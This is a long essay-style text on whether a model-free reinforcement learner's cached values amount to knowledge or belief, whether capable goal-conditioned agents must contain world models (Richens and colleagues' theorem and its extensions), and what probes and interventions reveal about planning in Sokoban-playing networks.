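The regress has a more recent version. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot acts intelligently, even if she doesn't check it intentionally. If using knowledge intelligently always takes know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view can reply that checking the blind spot is evidence of her know-how, although know-how need not guide every use of what she knows.

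Ryle also imagined a student who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the original premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw conclusions from them. Similarly, adding an entry to the learner's table that meant "choose the action with the higher value" would achieve nothing unless the learner already used its entries that way. So at least this part of the learner's ability is not a stored fact. But a planner must also be able to use its model, so this doesn't show that only habits involve know-how.

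Another objection to Stanley and Williamson is that knowing facts isn't enough for know-how. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner knows a fact about how she could swim, but she might still drown. One reply is that she knows only how she could swim after training, not how she can swim now. But a good swimmer could forget how she swims and then watch a recording of herself from the day before. She would learn how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown.

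Defenders of the view therefore usually say that a person with know-how grasps the fact in a practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it should explain. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing this practical way of grasping a fact to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Noë (2005) says in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

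The lever-pressing learner can press the lever, so it doesn't have the problem of the beginner in Pavese's comparison. But to know how to get sucrose, it would have to know that pressing is a way to get sucrose, and nothing in its table links the two. At most, the 9 represents pressing as a way to get reward. The learner can get sucrose, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers may have confused being able to do something with knowing how to do it.

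Ryle also pointed out that people acquire know-how gradually but can learn a fact all at once. The lever's value rises gradually towards 9, which resembles know-how, but estimates of facts can also improve gradually, as when a surveyor measures a hill several times.

### Knowledge without reflection

The learner can't give an argument for its 9, but many philosophers don't think knowledge requires one. According to reliabilists, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Hilary Kornblith applied this idea to animals in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), arguing that scientists need the notion of knowledge to explain how animals' ways of gathering information suit them to their environments, and that this knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

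The process that produced the 9 is reliable if the devices and foods stay the same and the learner keeps trying both, because the learner's values then settle at the right figures. But how reliable a process seems depends on how one describes it, a well-known difficulty for reliabilism. Learning from rewards in an unchanging cage is very reliable, but keeping an old value until the next press is unreliable if experimenters often change the food. A rat in a stable environment therefore has a better claim to knowledge than one whose foods keep changing, which seems right.

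Ernest Sosa's account deals better with the lucky 9. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target by luck rather than skill, for example if one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a belief animal knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. If the learner's original 9 is a belief, it qualifies, because it was correct through learning from the lever. The lucky 9 does not, because only the experimenter's choice of a new food made it correct.

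Sosa's reflective knowledge also requires a competent view that one's belief is true because of one's competence. The lever-pressing learner has no view of its values. A learner that also stored the uncertainty of each value, like the controllers Daw and colleagues proposed, would have some information about its own reliability, but much less than reflective knowledge requires.

John Hyman suggests that knowing a fact is an ability to be guided by it, that is, to do, want, believe or doubt something for the reason that it is so. Someone who knows that the shop closes at six can hurry because it closes at six, while someone who wrongly thinks it does can hurry only because she thinks so. This account suits habits better than one that requires the believer to have a justification. The fact that a lever gives better rewards may still guide a learner that would keep pressing it for a while if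 the rewards stopped. Similarly, a traveller who knows that her train leaves from platform 2 would go there until she heard about a change, and this doesn't mean she never knew.

A more serious problem is that the learner can use the fact about the lever for little more than pressing it. A person who knew that the lever gave more reward could also tell a friend, bet on it or guard the lever against a rival.

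### Is the 9 a belief?

Kornblith and Sosa both take knowledge to require belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, to believe something is to regard it as true, which typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. The learner does act as if pressing were more rewarding, but many philosophers think belief requires more than acting as if something were true.

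Donald Davidson set the highest standard for belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes his argument that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. He also thought that a dog could have a belief about a cat only if it had endless other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and can move around. One objection is that no two people share all the same background beliefs about anything, so on this view they could never have beliefs about the same things. Davidson's standard excludes both rats that plan and rats that act from habit, so it doesn't help explain what is special about habits.

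Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguishes human beliefs from subdoxastic states, meaning states below the level of belief. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness and combine freely with other beliefs in inference. Subdoxastic states help to produce beliefs but lack these two features. For example, a linguist may unconsciously follow a rule of grammar whenever she speaks. She may also believe that if people follow this rule, a certain theory is true. But she does not conclude that the theory is true, because her reasoning has no access to the rule. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, similarly contrasts implicit knowledge, which is available to a speaker's reasoning, with merely tacit knowledge.

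The 9 is only partly isolated. The learner compares it with the chain's 5.4 and can also use it to value something else. If opening a door leads to the lever, for instance, the value of opening the door will rise towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This is a little like inferring that the door is worth opening because the lever is worth pressing. But the learner can't combine the 9 with the fact that sucrose is now worthless, so it fails a devaluation test, and the 9 is subdoxastic by Stich's standard.

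*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects that this standard asks too much. It argues that we overestimate the sophistication of the states people express in words and underestimate that of the states that show only in behaviour. The commuter who drives past the shop, for example, also fails to combine things she knows. But she can combine them, and will when she remembers her errand, whereas the learner can never combine the 9 with what it knows about sucrose. This difference justifies some distinction, whether or not we call both states beliefs.

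Gareth Evans held that concepts must be able to recombine, a requirement he called the generality constraint. If someone can think that the lever is stiff and that the chain is rusty, she must also be able to think that the lever is rusty. Wright (1986), in discussing Evans, considers a rat that learns to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy, but the rat only avoids it. Evans concluded that the rat's state is not a belief.

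The learner's table almost meets the generality constraint, because any of its four actions could have any value. Pressing could have had 5.4 and pulling 9, for example. But this is easy to achieve when value is the only property the table can represent. The learner can't represent the lever as stiff, as left of the chain, or as a source of sucrose.

Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we should explain a pattern of behaviour by beliefs and wants only if no single mechanical generalisation covers all of it. If one simple mechanism makes a chameleon's tongue shoot out at any fly that comes near, we need not suppose that the chameleon has beliefs about flies. But some animals seek food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These occasions have in common only that the animal has evidence of a way to get food.

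The lever-pressing learner fails Bennett's test because it always makes the same response to the same sight. A network that plays video games might pass, because thousands of different screens can lead it to move left, and the simplest thing those screens have in common may be that moving left raises the score. If so, a system could pass the test without planning, as long as its learned response covered a wide enough variety of situations.

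### Reasons confined to one context

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley agrees that full concepts must recombine freely but argues that an animal can act for reasons without having such concepts. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this in pursuing various goals. The same monkey can't use similar facts about trees to work out that one has more fruit than another. Hurley claims only that there could be such an animal, with its own reasons for acting but unable to extend its reasoning from social life to food.

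Some animals extend what they learn further than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honeybees that learned to fly down the corridor that matched the colour of the room they had entered through. When the experimenters used smells instead of colours, the bees flew down the corridor with the matching smell.

Hurley holds that an animal that acts for reasons must be able to separate means from ends, so that it can try several means to one end or use one means for several ends. There must also be a difference between making a mistake in pursuing one goal and correctly pursuing another. This requires fairly complex control and a history that gives the animal's behaviour a function. A thermostat has a simple form of means-end flexibility, but nothing about its own dispositions makes its behaviour a mistake.

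The lever-pressing learner has almost the opposite problem. Given what its training selected for, pressing for worthless sucrose can reasonably be called a mistake. But the cached value of 9 combines the means with the value of the end, so the learner can't change one without the other. Hurley's argument therefore supports the claim that a moderately trained rat acts for reasons, but not the same claim about a learner that has only cached values. Hurley does allow that knowledge of how to do things can be implicit in a procedure tied to one context, which fairly describes what the learner has.

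### Describing and directing at once

The 9 describes how rewarding pressing is, but it also helps to make the learner press. Millikan argues that some simple representations both describe and direct. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in Doctor Dolittle with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, for example, she calls and her chicks come to eat. Her call describes a fact, that there is food here now, and directs the chicks to come and eat it. The call presumably leads straight to action, without the chicks forming a belief about the food, consulting their desire to eat and concluding that they should go.

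Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations are more basic than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a description only by combining it with a goal, and a goal only by combining it with facts. Both require some inference, but the animal can use a pushmi-pullyu representation without any.

The value of 9 seems to be a good example because it represents pressing as rewarding and leads to pressing without any reasoning about beliefs and desires.

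The comparison with the hen is imperfect because her call is enough to bring the chicks, whereas the 9 leads to pressing only when the chain's value is lower. If the chain's value rose to 12, the learner would stop pressing the lever even though its value was still 9. The learner presses because of both values and the rule for choosing between them. By itself, the 9 is closer to a description of how much reward pressing brings. A learner that stores only a link from the sight of the lever to pressing has something much closer to a pure instruction.

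Ward would probably deny that the 9 represents a goal. She argues that a state represents an outcome to bring about only if it can bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. But a nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract is just a trigger. If pressing is a single fixed movement, the 9 is also part of a trigger. A real rat might push the lever down with either paw or its nose, in which case something in the rat could represent the lever going down as the outcome. It still wouldn't represent getting sucrose, because the rat's habit wouldn't lead it to try any other way of getting sucrose.

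Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's wider theory implies that all representations both describe and direct. If he is right, both the 9 and the planner's record that the lever gives sucrose do this. They would still differ in how they can combine with other information.

### The verdicts on the cached value

Knowing a means would be knowing that pressing brings a particular outcome, which is useful whether or not the learner currently wants that outcome. Knowing a value would be knowing how much reward pressing brings. The table applies each account to the cached value of 9 at the end of training, before the sucrose loses its worth. Several of these philosophers never discuss cached values, so the verdicts are inferred from their views.

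| Account | What the 9 represents | When it is false | What it can combine with | Knowledge of a means, a value or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | nothing; it is part of a habit | never, though pressing can fail | not relevant | neither |
| Kasirzadeh and McGeer | not at issue; it underlies an ability | not at issue, though the ability can fail | little outside its training | neither; an ability close to a habit |
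| Stanley and Williamson | at most, that pressing is a way to get reward | when pressing brings no reward | an action the learner can perform | a means to reward, if it is knowledge, but not to sucrose |
| Kornblith | how well pressing pays | when pressing pays a different amount | no special requirement | a value, if it is a belief |
| Sosa | how well pressing pays | when pressing pays a different amount | no special requirement for animal knowledge | a value, if it is a belief |
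| Hyman | that pressing pays better, together with the chain's value | when pulling pays as well or better | very few actions, and no doubts or plans | a value, in a very limited form |
| Stich | how well pressing pays, below the level of belief | when pressing pays a different amount | other values, but not the fact that sucrose is worthless | neither |
| Evans | the worth of an action, without full concepts | when pressing pays a different amount | no properties except worth | neither |
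| Bennett | no belief, since a simple rule explains the pressing | not relevant | not relevant | neither |
| Hurley | the means and the value of the end in one | when pressing no longer serves its function | no new means or ends | neither as a reason; at most practical know-how |
| Millikan | how well pressing pays, and an instruction to press | when higher values no longer go with better pay | no inference needed | represents a value; knowledge is a further question |

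The learner does not know that the lever gives sucrose under any of these accounts. Kornblith and Stich could agree about everything the learner can do and still disagree about whether to call the 9 a belief. I think it is reasonable to say that the learner knows which device gives more reward, as long as we add that it can use this knowledge for little besides choosing between the devices. If we deny that it knows this, it is hard to say what it lost when the 9 became correct only by luck, since the number and the behaviour stayed the same.

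The learner stores only one value for pressing, regardless of which food it wants. Suppose it instead stored one value for when it wants sucrose and another for when it wants grain. If eating the food it wants gives a reward of 1 and eating the other gives 0, pressing would have a value of 0.9 when it wants sucrose and 0 when it wants grain. Anyone comparing the two values could tell that the lever delivers sucrose.

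## Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

A learner that keeps separate values for when it wants sucrose and when it wants grain contains information about which device delivers which food. A system that could pursue hundreds of goals might have to contain a full world model, meaning enough information to predict how each action changes the environment.

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour is possible without a model of the world, because the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking at a room doesn't need to store where the chairs are, because it can steer round each chair when it gets there. Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of this kind between sensing and acting. A historical review with the same title quotes his later remark that critics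 often took him to reject representation altogether. It also quotes his description of the assumption he opposed, that a machine needs an objective model in which it identifies individual things and tracks them over time.

### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years earlier, Conant and Ashby had claimed to prove the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They also concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

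A regulator acts on a system, and the two together produce an outcome. Suppose the weather is mild or cold and a device can switch a heater on or off. Leaving the heater off in mild weather or on in cold weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, and the other two combinations make it too hot or too cold. Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, which is low when the outcome is predictable and zero when it is always the same.

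Conant and Ashby prove this by supposing that the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same weather. If the two actions led to different temperatures, the regulator could make the temperature more predictable by favouring one of them, so it would not be the best. If they led to the same temperature, it could drop one without making the temperature less predictable. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes only one action in each state of the system. Its actions are a mapping of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

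A mapping from states to actions is a "model" only in a very weak sense. A reflex that always gives the same response to the same stimulus is one too. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weathers, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, and even that counts as a mapping. The mapping from weather to heater settings doesn't include what would happen if the heater stayed off in the cold. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the outcome is good, since a device that kept the room at 5 degrees all year would have a perfect score. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators could do equally well without being models, though these regulators would be unnecessarily complex.

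One of their own examples shows how little foresight good regulation needs. When ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in her brain rises without falling first, because her nervous system detects the cold at her skin and reacts before her blood cools. A fixed connection from the skin to the muscles could produce this response, even though it looks like anticipation.

Conant and Ashby could find no natural boundary between models and other things, and the problem remains. Zhu (2026) finds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Any proof that agents need world models must therefore start with a definition strict enough to make the result interesting.

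### Policies that take goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A world model must give an approximately correct probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A record of the current state, such as the maze network's record of where the cheese is, does not qualify.

The agents are goal-conditioned policies, which receive both the current goal and the situation as input. A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may also have to achieve several simple goals in order, or have a choice between several such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so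 the robot's goal has a depth of three.

The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. Suppose a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or find an engineer, and the best policy would manage one or the other 80% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal up to some maximum depth, n. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent was trained, how it works inside or whether its preferences are rational.

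They do assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out irreversible accidents.

Theorem 1 then says that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out every transition probability to within a certain error. If p is the true probability:

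error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles deeper goals.

### Getting a probability out of an agent

The proof works by giving the agent a series of goals and watching its first move for each one. Suppose a robot stands near a stiff lever that goes down in 70% of presses and then springs back up. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left, then go to the lever and press it ten times, with the lever going down at most k times. Or it can turn right and do the same, with the lever going down more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the lever goes down, so it can only bet on the more likely result. Its first turn shows which bet it made.

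| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The experimenter increases k one step at a time and finds that an optimal robot changes its bet at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. An optimal robot changes its bet at 7 only if the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The experimenter can stop the robot after each first turn, so the robot never has to press the lever.

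Each try takes two steps, pressing the lever and getting the specified result, so ten tries plus the first turn make a goal of depth 21. The theorem's bound is then √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.145. This is looser than the range of 0.65 to 0.74 because it comes from a general inequality that also covers agents that make mistakes.

A robot with a failure rate of one half may make the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It may therefore turn left at k = 6, where the chances are 0.35 and 0.65, or turn right at k = 7, where they are 0.38 and 0.62. At k = 5 and k = 8 it must make the better bet. It must therefore change its bet at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. Greater depth can make up for even a very high failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 201, the bound is again 0.145.

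The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the lever went down in less than about 6.7% of presses, ten presses would probably all fail, and an optimal robot would turn left for every k. It could therefore pursue all these goals perfectly whether the lever worked 1% or 6% of the time. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not learn about improbable transitions. This could matter in practice because some rare outcomes are serious.

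Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces the whole world model. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a goal, so their method needs an agent that pursues the goals it is given. A game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level when told to fetch the coin would give misleading results.

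### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless for goals of depth one, because n − 1 is then zero. Theorem 2 covers agents that are perfect at goals they must achieve at the next step but may fail at all longer ones. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy implies no bounds on any transition probability.

For each immediate goal, the agent takes the action most likely to achieve it. But if all the actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, however likely those effects are. The agent's choices are then compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

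The policy still contains some information about consequences. If an agent that needs a pellet at the next step presses a lever when it could have pulled a chain, pressing must be at least as likely as pulling to produce one. An observer can't tell whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The policy contains a ranking, as the model-free learner's two stored values did. Long goals reveal more because the experimenter can use them to compare the lever's success rate with a chosen number, such as seven successes in ten. An experimenter who already knew that the chain worked half the time could learn something about the lever's success rate from a single choice between the two.

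Neither theorem has much bearing on the most familiar kind of goal, reaching some place eventually. In the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, an agent wandering at random is certain to reach any given state eventually. Their goals have no deadlines, so even perfect success at getting home from anywhere would not be evidence of a world model. Their theorem depends on goals that require the agent to judge how likely something is.

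### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where an action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

The goals were simpler than those in the proof. They made the agent choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. If a lever works 70% of the time, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than a single failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. An optimal agent's choices in these two cases show that the lever's probability of working is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

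| Maximum goal depth | Mean error after 500 training steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals gave better estimates, especially from well-trained agents. They helped little with an agent that had only 500 steps of experience, because what it had learned limited the quality of its choices. Richens and colleagues describe the figures as averages over every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 possible next states, guessing zero for every probability would give a mean error of 0.05, so if that description is exact, only the estimates from the better-trained agents were more accurate than guessing zero.

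At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell with depth at roughly the rate suggested by the theorem. This is encouraging because no real agent is reliable at every goal.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agents need models, because each agent already had an explicit model, learned from its random movements, and planned with it. The experiment shows that the extraction method can recover a model known to be there using only the agent's choices. The claim that a network trained without a model acquires one depends on the theorem, which applies only if the network is good enough at the right goals.

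### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent might try to do without information by choosing at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, it wins half the time however stiff the lever is, because one of the two results must occur. The best policy can at most win every time, so the robot always does at least half as well, and its failure rate is at most one half. Cifuentes proves that an agent with a failure rate below one half can't do without information in this way. When one result is much more likely than the other, the agent must favour it, and an experimenter can see where its preference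 changes. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't choose at random. For a perfect agent and ten presses of the lever, the bound is about 0.32 if the agent may choose at random and 0.145 if it doesn't.

The result for hidden states is stranger, because a robot that is blind and can't tell one place from another can still do as well as any robot at the goals in the proof. After its first turn, it moves about and presses at random, and if it carries on for long enough, it will press the lever ten times. As Cifuentes points out, the robot may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. It only needs to get its first turn right, and the right choice still depends on how often the lever works.

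He suggests two changes that would make the result less odd. One is to state goals in terms of what the agent observes. A robot to which every place looked the same could then be perfect without any information about the world. The other is to penalise delay, which he thinks might make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough to reveal the probabilities. These goals have only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, whereas "at most 7 of 10" requires an agent to be good at goals that combine 968 different orders of success and failure. He also proves that with the simpler goals, the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

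These extensions make the theorem apply to more agents, but they also show that the proof depends on little of an agent's competence. The blind robot cannot tell where it is or what its next press will do, yet it contains a world model because it makes the right bets.

### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also say the theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

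Suppose an engineer who knows how often the lever works writes a table with the best first turn for every k. A robot that followed the table would pass the test perfectly, and an experimenter could recover the probability from its turns. But the robot would not have learned the probability or ever use it as a number. Only the experimenter would combine the ten separate entries into a fact about the lever. An agent can therefore contain information, in the sense that someone can recover it from the agent's behavior, without having knowledge. Richens and colleagues often write that a capable agent must have *learned* a world model, but their proof concerns only the finished policy and would apply equally to one that was copied or found by luck.

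The theorem is still more than a convenient way of describing the agent. Other theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that one can find beliefs and desires to fit even an agent that acts at random. Their theorem applies only to agents that succeed in the real environment, and no agent can succeed at these bets across many levers without depending in some way on how the levers work.

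But because the theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds, it recovers facts about the environment, not the agent's view of them. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes, but this presupposes that the agent has a model. The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans so badly with it that its bets reveal nothing, in which case researchers would have to look inside the agent.

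Even an accurate world model of this kind can leave out what causes what. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light and a buzzer together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the light sets off the buzzer. It needs to know this only if someone unplugs the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

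### One goal at a time

The theorem does not cover the usual case of habit, which is a policy with one fixed goal. An overtrained rat presses a lever because it responds to the lever in the same way each time, not because an experimenter has just given it one of many possible goals.

A policy like this can't contain a full world model in the sense of the theorem. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simple policy for one goal is a list of 20 actions, one for each state. The world model consists of 100 sets of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The same 20 actions would be best in very different worlds, so the list isn't enough to work out the probabilities.

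So the theorem is compatible with much of what Brooks had in mind. A robot that avoids obstacles and follows walls has a few fixed goals, and nothing in the proof suggests that it needs a world model. The theorem does count against his larger claim that all intelligent behaviour is possible without one, at least if intelligence includes doing well at a wide range of new goals that depend on probabilities. Even then, Brooks could accept that an observer can reconstruct a model from the robot's behaviour but deny that the robot stores or consults one.

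Richens and colleagues also argue that engineers have less reason to prefer model-free methods, because a general agent can't avoid acquiring a world model. These methods were attractive partly because they seemed to avoid the work of modelling. This is a reasonable point about motivation, but the theorem doesn't show that model-free training works badly. It implies that if a network trained that way becomes good enough at the right goals, its policy contains a world model too.

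They also suggest that the theorem could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination evolved in animals. An animal that risked death whenever it failed would have to succeed at new tasks the first time, so it would need a world model, which could support these abilities. This explanation is more speculative, because many animals meet a fairly narrow range of goals in familiar surroundings, and evolution could equip them with a separate policy for each goal.

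### Passing a devaluation test without planning

Goal-conditioned policies make the outcome devaluation test harder to interpret. For example, the learner with separate values for each food it might want has the following stored values after training.

| Food the learner wants | Value of pressing the lever | Value of pulling the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | 0.9 | 0 |
| Grain | 0 | 0.9 |

The learner presses the lever while it wants sucrose. The experimenter then makes sucrose repulsive, and the learner comes to want grain. At the next opportunity, it switches to the second row of cached values and pulls the chain, without any new experience of the lever, as the test requires. It never searches through possible futures or predicts what pressing would bring.

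A rat that passes the test could be doing something similar. It would need to have worked for each food when it wanted only that one, because otherwise the second row would be empty. (A neural network might manage without this by generalising from similar goals.) Something would also have to turn the rat's experience of illness into a change in what it wants. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats must taste a food when thirsty before thirst affects how hard they work for it, which suggests that this step can itself require learning.

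An animal that passes a devaluation test may therefore be goal-directed, in the psychologists' sense, without having a model of the kind a planner searches. Researchers who use the test to tell model-based from model-free control assume that the animal has no cached values for its different wants.

Swapping the foods that the two devices deliver gives a better chance of telling the learner from a planner. Suppose that after the swap, both try each device once while they want sucrose. The planner now knows that the lever gives grain and the chain gives sucrose. With a learning rate of one half and a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's value for the lever in the sucrose row falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and its value for the chain rises from 0 to 0.45. Its grain row stays the same because it did not want grain during those trials. If both then want grain, the planner presses the lever, while the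 learner pulls the chain and gets sucrose.

The planner stores each fact about the devices once and can use it for any goal. The learner has spread the same facts across its rows and has to correct each row separately. Experimenters can detect this difference from behavior alone. But a system that adjusts to a new goal straight away isn't necessarily planning. The learner could do the same if its training rule revised the values for every food after each try, including foods it did not want at the time. One try of each device would bring both values in its grain row to 0.45, and a second try of each would put the lever ahead, at 0.675 to 0.225. When the learner came to want grain, it would look up these values and press the lever straight away.

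## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

Behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system plans, but researchers can look for planning inside an artificial network. They ask whether the network represents the outcomes of its possible actions, and whether its choice depends on that representation. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't answer these questions, since it shows only that an observer could recover a model from a capable enough policy.

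None of the networks described here runs a separate search program when it chooses. Among the main examples, several networks learned a puzzle game from reward alone, two learned chess from the results of programs that do search, and the language models learned to continue human writing.

Current reasoning models (language models that write intermediate steps before answering) often write a plan in words. This section is about what happens before a model writes anything, or when it answers without written reasoning.

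### Reading a network and changing it

A network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these activations to predict something, such as which way the network will push a box several moves later. If the probe predicts well in new cases, the activations contain information about that later push.

That information may be little more than the current position. If a corridor has only one exit, anyone who knows where the walls are can predict where a player will leave it. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one that gets only the raw board, or with one fitted to a network with random connections. Even a probe that predicts much better than these doesn't show that the network uses that information. The network might compute its likely next push as a by-product and choose its move in some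 other way, much as the commuter knows where the shop is and drives past it.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe reads from its activations. Researchers change the activations to represent a different future and check whether the network's action changes to match. Suppose two of the network's activations for a certain square are 3 and 1. A probe scores "a box will go up from here" as twice the first number and "no box will leave here" as three times the second, so "up" wins by 6 to 3. The researchers then add 3 to the second number, and "no box" wins by 12 to 6. This arithmetic guarantees that the probe's reading changes, but the network's behaviour could stay the same. If the network stops pushing boxes over that square, and random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, its choice depended on what the probe was reading.

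### Extra time to think

The first evidence came from behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Their best design kept a memory from one move to the next and ran its layers three times per move. After a billion steps of model-free reinforcement learning, it solved 99% of the test levels. A competing design that simulated future moves solved 84%.

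Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the networks kept computing and the board stayed the same. This improved their performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler network with a memory did not improve.

This result is better evidence of planning than a high score, because a lookup table gives the same answer however long one waits. It shows that the network had not finished some useful computation, but not what that computation was. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, and asked whether anyone should deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. But if planning means working out consequences when choosing, a network could imitate a planner perfectly without planning.

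*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve medium levels without extra time.

### Routes on a Sokoban board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to study a network of the same design. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer of the network held for that square. These probes did far better than others given only the raw board.

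When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate while the network made no moves. In some levels a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct one turned out to be blocked.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the solution. In 200 levels the player had to choose between the routes, and in another 200 a box could take either one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route, and an arrow pointing along the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level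 by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player's route, probe's patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied widely, and some must have worked quite often. But the probe's patterns did better in every layer, so the network's moves depend on its representation of later moves.

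Bush and colleagues say planning also requires evaluating plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network appeared to drop a bad route. A network could represent a route and follow it without ever comparing it with another.

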